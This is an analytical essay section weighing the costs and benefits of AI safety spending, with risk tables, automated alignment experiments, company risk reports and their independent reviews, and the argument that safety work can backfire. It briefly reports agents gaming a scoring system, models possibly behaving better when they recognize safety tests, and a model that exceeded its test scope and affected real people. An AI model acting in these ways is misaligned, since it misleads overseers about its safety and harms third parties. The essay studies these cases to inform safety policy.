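The table applies Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions of $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate to two programs at three levels of ten-year risk. The first program is their $400 billion package, which on the cautious estimate removes 5.4% of the total risk from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The second is a $10 billion program for AI alone, assumed to remove 1% of the risk from AI.

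| Ten-year risk | Return per dollar, $400 billion package | Return per dollar, $10 billion AI program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.09 | $0.65 |
| 1% | $0.87 | $6.50 |
| 10% | $8.70 | $65 |

The tournament's forecasts give a rough range for the probability of 5 billion deaths, because its catastrophe question has a lower threshold and its extinction question a higher one. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, the superforecasters' medians come to between 0.01% and 0.26% per decade, at which the AI program would return between 7 cents and $1.70 per dollar. The experts' medians come to between 0.4% and 1.8%, for a return of $2.50 to $12. The superforecasters could reasonably reject the program, while the experts would approve it across almost all of their range, even with the UK practitioner's minimum ratio of 3 to 1.

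Assuming that research removes 1% of the risk in every row probably exaggerates the difference between the rows. People who put the risk at 10% often do so because they think powerful AI will be very hard to control. Christiano, for example, told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. Someone with that view may expect $10 billion of research to remove a smaller share of the risk than someone would who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely and the remaining problems are easy to fix.

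## Evidence on what AI safety measures achieve and cost

The assumption that $10 billion of research would remove 1% of the risk from AI is a guess, like every other effectiveness figure in the benefit-cost calculations for AI. Researchers have measured how much some methods reduce bad behavior in AI models, but nobody has measured how much any method reduces the probability of a catastrophe. Costs are uncertain too, because the most expensive safety measure may be delay, which research budgets don't include.

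### Failures that researchers can measure

The best measurements concern faults for which standard tests already exist. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten such faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small open model, running the training and comparing scores. Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one.

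Scores improved for all ten faults. For each, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements were partial, though. In the sycophancy runs the paper breaks down, the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computers that trained the models.

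In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After 60 hours, the best version it produced scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

### From a failure rate to a probability

Earthquake tests also differ from real disasters, but engineers can relate the results to real losses. They put a full-size building, or part of one, on a shake table, a platform that reproduces the ground motion of a recorded earthquake. If a brace halves the damage in this test, they can use the loss models behind the benefit-cost ratios for American buildings to estimate how much it would reduce expected annual loss. After the next real earthquake, they can inspect braced buildings and correct the estimate.

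A lower deception score, like a shake-table result without a loss model, doesn't provide an estimate of the losses prevented. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are proxies for how models behave in use, and they did not check whether the gains survive further training on other tasks. Their method also needs a test to improve against, so it can't correct a fault that nobody has discovered. Nobody knows how much of the danger comes from undiscovered faults. If they accounted for 90% of it, halving the danger from every measured fault would remove 5% of the total, compared with 45% if they accounted for 10%.

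Even a perfect measure of the right fault would be hard to convert into a probability of catastrophe. Suppose AI systems get a million chances to cause a catastrophe, each with the same small probability.

| Chance of catastrophe each time | Probability of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1% |

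Making the system ten times safer removes about 37% of the danger at the top of the table and about 90% at the bottom. The value of the same laboratory result could therefore vary greatly with how dangerous the system was beforehand.

An AI model may recognize a safety test and behave better because of it, which a building on a shake table can't do. Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on the companies' alignment tests. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk nascent.

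*The Economics of p(doom)* distinguishes between two meanings of alignment that the test scores do not separate. In today's models, alignment usually means gradually reducing unwanted outputs. For an AI that could take over economic and political decisions, it would mean having goals compatible with human flourishing, and people might be unable to correct a mistake.

### Low risk because of limited capability

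AI companies have begun to publish arguments that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic judged it unlikely that its models had strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely that they had severe, pervasive misalignment that its tests had missed. If they did have such misalignment, Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

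Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

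The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. Their conclusion still matters for a benefit-cost calculation because it concerns the probability of a catastrophe and provides no evidence that safety spending lowered it. Similarly, if a town stays dry because its river hasn't risen, that isn't evidence that its flood wall works.

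AI models' limited capability also protects against catastrophe, but this protection disappears as they improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review with much more access to Anthropic's data, again found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

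Experience with current models is somewhat reassuring. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is weaker evidence about a more capable successor. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher posting as evhub (2025) judged most current models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

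Testing has also revealed a model doing harm outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The testers had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. The result is therefore evidence of what the model may do without those safeguards, but not of how much they would have helped.

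### Experts disagree about which research will help

A government could fund safety research without knowing its exact effect, as governments do with much medical research, but it would still have to choose between projects. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI model had written in response to realistic research questions. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, about the 50% expected by chance.

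Agreement rose to 68% after researchers talked through their differences in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that the researchers felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised it to 77%. On the resulting 92 pairs, the best AI model matched the experts' choice 60% of the time, and few models did detectably better than guessing. Some of the initial disagreement had trivial causes, such as a researcher misreading a proposal, but some came from different views about whether a technique would work, which is what a funder needs to know.

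FEMA can rank flood projects by modeled savings, even if the models are imperfect. Funders of AI safety research have no comparable ranking, so their next dollar may go to a project that is no better than average. Agreement among experts is the best available substitute because no catastrophe has shown which methods work, but it wouldn't prove that the experts were right.

Automating the research could lower its cost but also hide mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing the research might produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then believe a dangerous system was safe and release it. In the experiment on ten faults, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None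 of these attempts became a reported method, but the count excludes any cheating that their monitor missed.

### Misuse is easier to analyze than loss of control

Analysts can estimate effectiveness more easily when the danger comes from people misusing AI. For example, some companies that make DNA to order screen the orders for genetic sequences from dangerous germs, and testers can place disguised orders and count how many get through. If, hypothetically, screening caught 80% of dangerous orders but half of all attackers could find a supplier that doesn't screen, it would stop 40% of attempts. Analysts can use past epidemics to estimate the loss, so the main missing number is how many people would attempt an attack. That number is hard to find, and attackers, unlike floods, look for gaps in protection.

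Filters on AI models can be tested in similar ways. AI companies use classifiers, programs that check requests and answers, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had failed to notice, and revised an earlier risk rating for the worse. A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests in tests would block only about 8% over a year if it were missing for eleven of the twelve months, assuming the gap exposed every user, which may not have happened here. As with the poorly maintained embankments on the Rohini, what matters is how well the filter works in practice.

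Safety measures are harder to test against loss of control than against misuse, because the attacker would be the AI itself. Researchers test monitoring systems against simulated misbehaving AI, but the simulations use strategies that people or existing models can think of, and a more capable system might find others. A benefit-cost ratio for DNA screening or misuse filters would therefore rest on better evidence than one for research on controlling superintelligence, even if loss of control is the larger danger.

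### What safety costs

The earlier estimates of direct spending to reduce catastrophic AI risk, all under $100 million a year, are now too low. The UK AI Security Institute alone had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025. Any current total depends on what counts as safety work, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it more marketable.

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is about 5% to 9% of the system's price. The estimate covers uses such as screening job applicants, so it is of little help in working out what rules would cost the few companies that build the most advanced models.

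American proposals for testing and approving such models would impose mostly staff costs and delays. In a hypothetical case where five developers each need 50 more people at $500,000 a year, staff would cost $125 million a year, or $1.25 billion over a decade. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, the benefits would match those costs if the rules lowered the ten-year probability of catastrophe by about 1 in 500,000. But if the rules also delayed a model worth $100 billion a year to its users by one month, the delay would cost about $8 billion, more than six times the decade's staff costs.

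Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. The companies lost time, which no estimate of safety funding includes.

### How much risk the benefits would justify

Delaying AI might postpone large gains in income and health. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks what chance of extinction would be worth accepting for those gains. In his thought experiment, AI has a one-time chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises economic growth to 10% a year. People with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 would accept a 33% chance of extinction, while those with a coefficient of 2 or 3 would accept 2% or less.

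The difference comes from how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich. With a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. With a coefficient of 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, so rich people gain more from living longer than from consuming more.

In a simplified example, a year of life at today's standard of living is worth five times a year's consumption, and AI raises consumption immediately. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1, a tenfold rise in consumption increases yearly well-being from 5 to 7.3, so people would accept a chance of death of up to 1 − 5/7.3, or 32%. With a coefficient of 2, it increases well-being only to 5.9, and no amount of wealth could raise it above 6.

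| Rise in consumption | Acceptable risk, coefficient 1 | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 32% | 15% | 9% |
| 1,000-fold | 58% | 17% | 9% |

Jones's limits for coefficients of 2 and 3 are lower than these because ordinary growth would eventually bring much of the same wealth without AI.

Jones finds that if AI also halved the death rate, even people with a coefficient of 3 would accept a 25% chance of extinction. A rough calculation gives the same figure. If people have a 1% chance of dying each year and discount the future by 1%, the rest of their lives is worth about 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 years, and a 75% chance of 67 years is worth about 50. Someone who will otherwise die of cancer cares about the total risk of death, not only the risk from AI. The argument leaves out future generations, for whom extinction is a far greater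 loss than a delayed cure.

The same reasoning gives a break-even point for delaying AI. About 60 million people die each year, so an AI that halved the death rate would save 30 million a year. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.4 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a twentieth of deaths at first, the break-even point would fall to 0.04 points. People who share Christiano's view of the danger could easily believe that a year would achieve this, provided that developers used the time to make AI safer rather than taking the same risk a year later.

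Calculations of the best delay are sensitive to details. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online post that extends Jones's paper, estimates the optimal length of a pause. Its author found a coding error in 2025, and with the corrected code a pause is optimal in some cases. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the planner may prefer not to build transformative AI at all if nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero.

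### Safety work that could backfire

Safety work that achieves its goal may still increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. Training language models on human feedback began partly as safety research, and it also helped turn them into products with hundreds of millions of users. A system that seems safe attracts investment and wider use, much as a levee encourages building on a flood plain.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, turn this worry into a general argument against safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall. Giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. The argument about AI has four premises:

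- AI is certain to suffer a safety failure at some point, meaning an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
- People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The premises imply that people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, because anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise.

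Optimists reject the first premise because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety depends on fallible people and institutions, and that it gets harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing harm requires no precision. Even if AI helped with safety, a brief lapse could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they don't make failure certain. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave only a 62% chance of even a much smaller AI disaster by 2050.

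If failure is not certain, the argument depends on how much safety work reduces the chance of failure and how much worse it makes a failure that still happens. Suppose safety work cuts the chance from 50% to 20%, but the failure would kill 1 million people instead of 100,000. Expected deaths then rise from 50,000 to 200,000, so the safety work does harm. If the failure would kill only 200,000, expected deaths fall to 40,000. The argument is also weaker if AI without safety measures could already kill everyone, since a later failure could hardly kill more people. Cappelen and colleagues accept that a maximum level of damage would limit the argument, but they suggest that AI might do worse than kill everyone, for example by enslaving people.

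Others accept that AI will fail and propose to limit the damage, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it, and that such measures can also postpone failures until AI is more powerful. They concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock, for example, would make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she falls, so they could be worth installing even if she climbs higher.

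Another reply is that later failures matter too. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but 2,000 fewer people die overall. Cappelen and colleagues agree that saving the village is right when the later attacks are certain, but an early AI disaster might prevent a later one by frightening people into caution. The 2026 incidents give some support to the idea that people learn from failures, since the companies slowed part of their training after events far less severe than a disaster that kills 10,000 people.

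The argument doesn't cover every safety measure. Cappelen and colleagues exempt sterilizing surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. DNA screening and vaccine factories don't help anyone build more powerful AI, so the third premise fails for them. The premise is more plausible for research that makes AI reliable enough for companies to sell more of it and give it more power.
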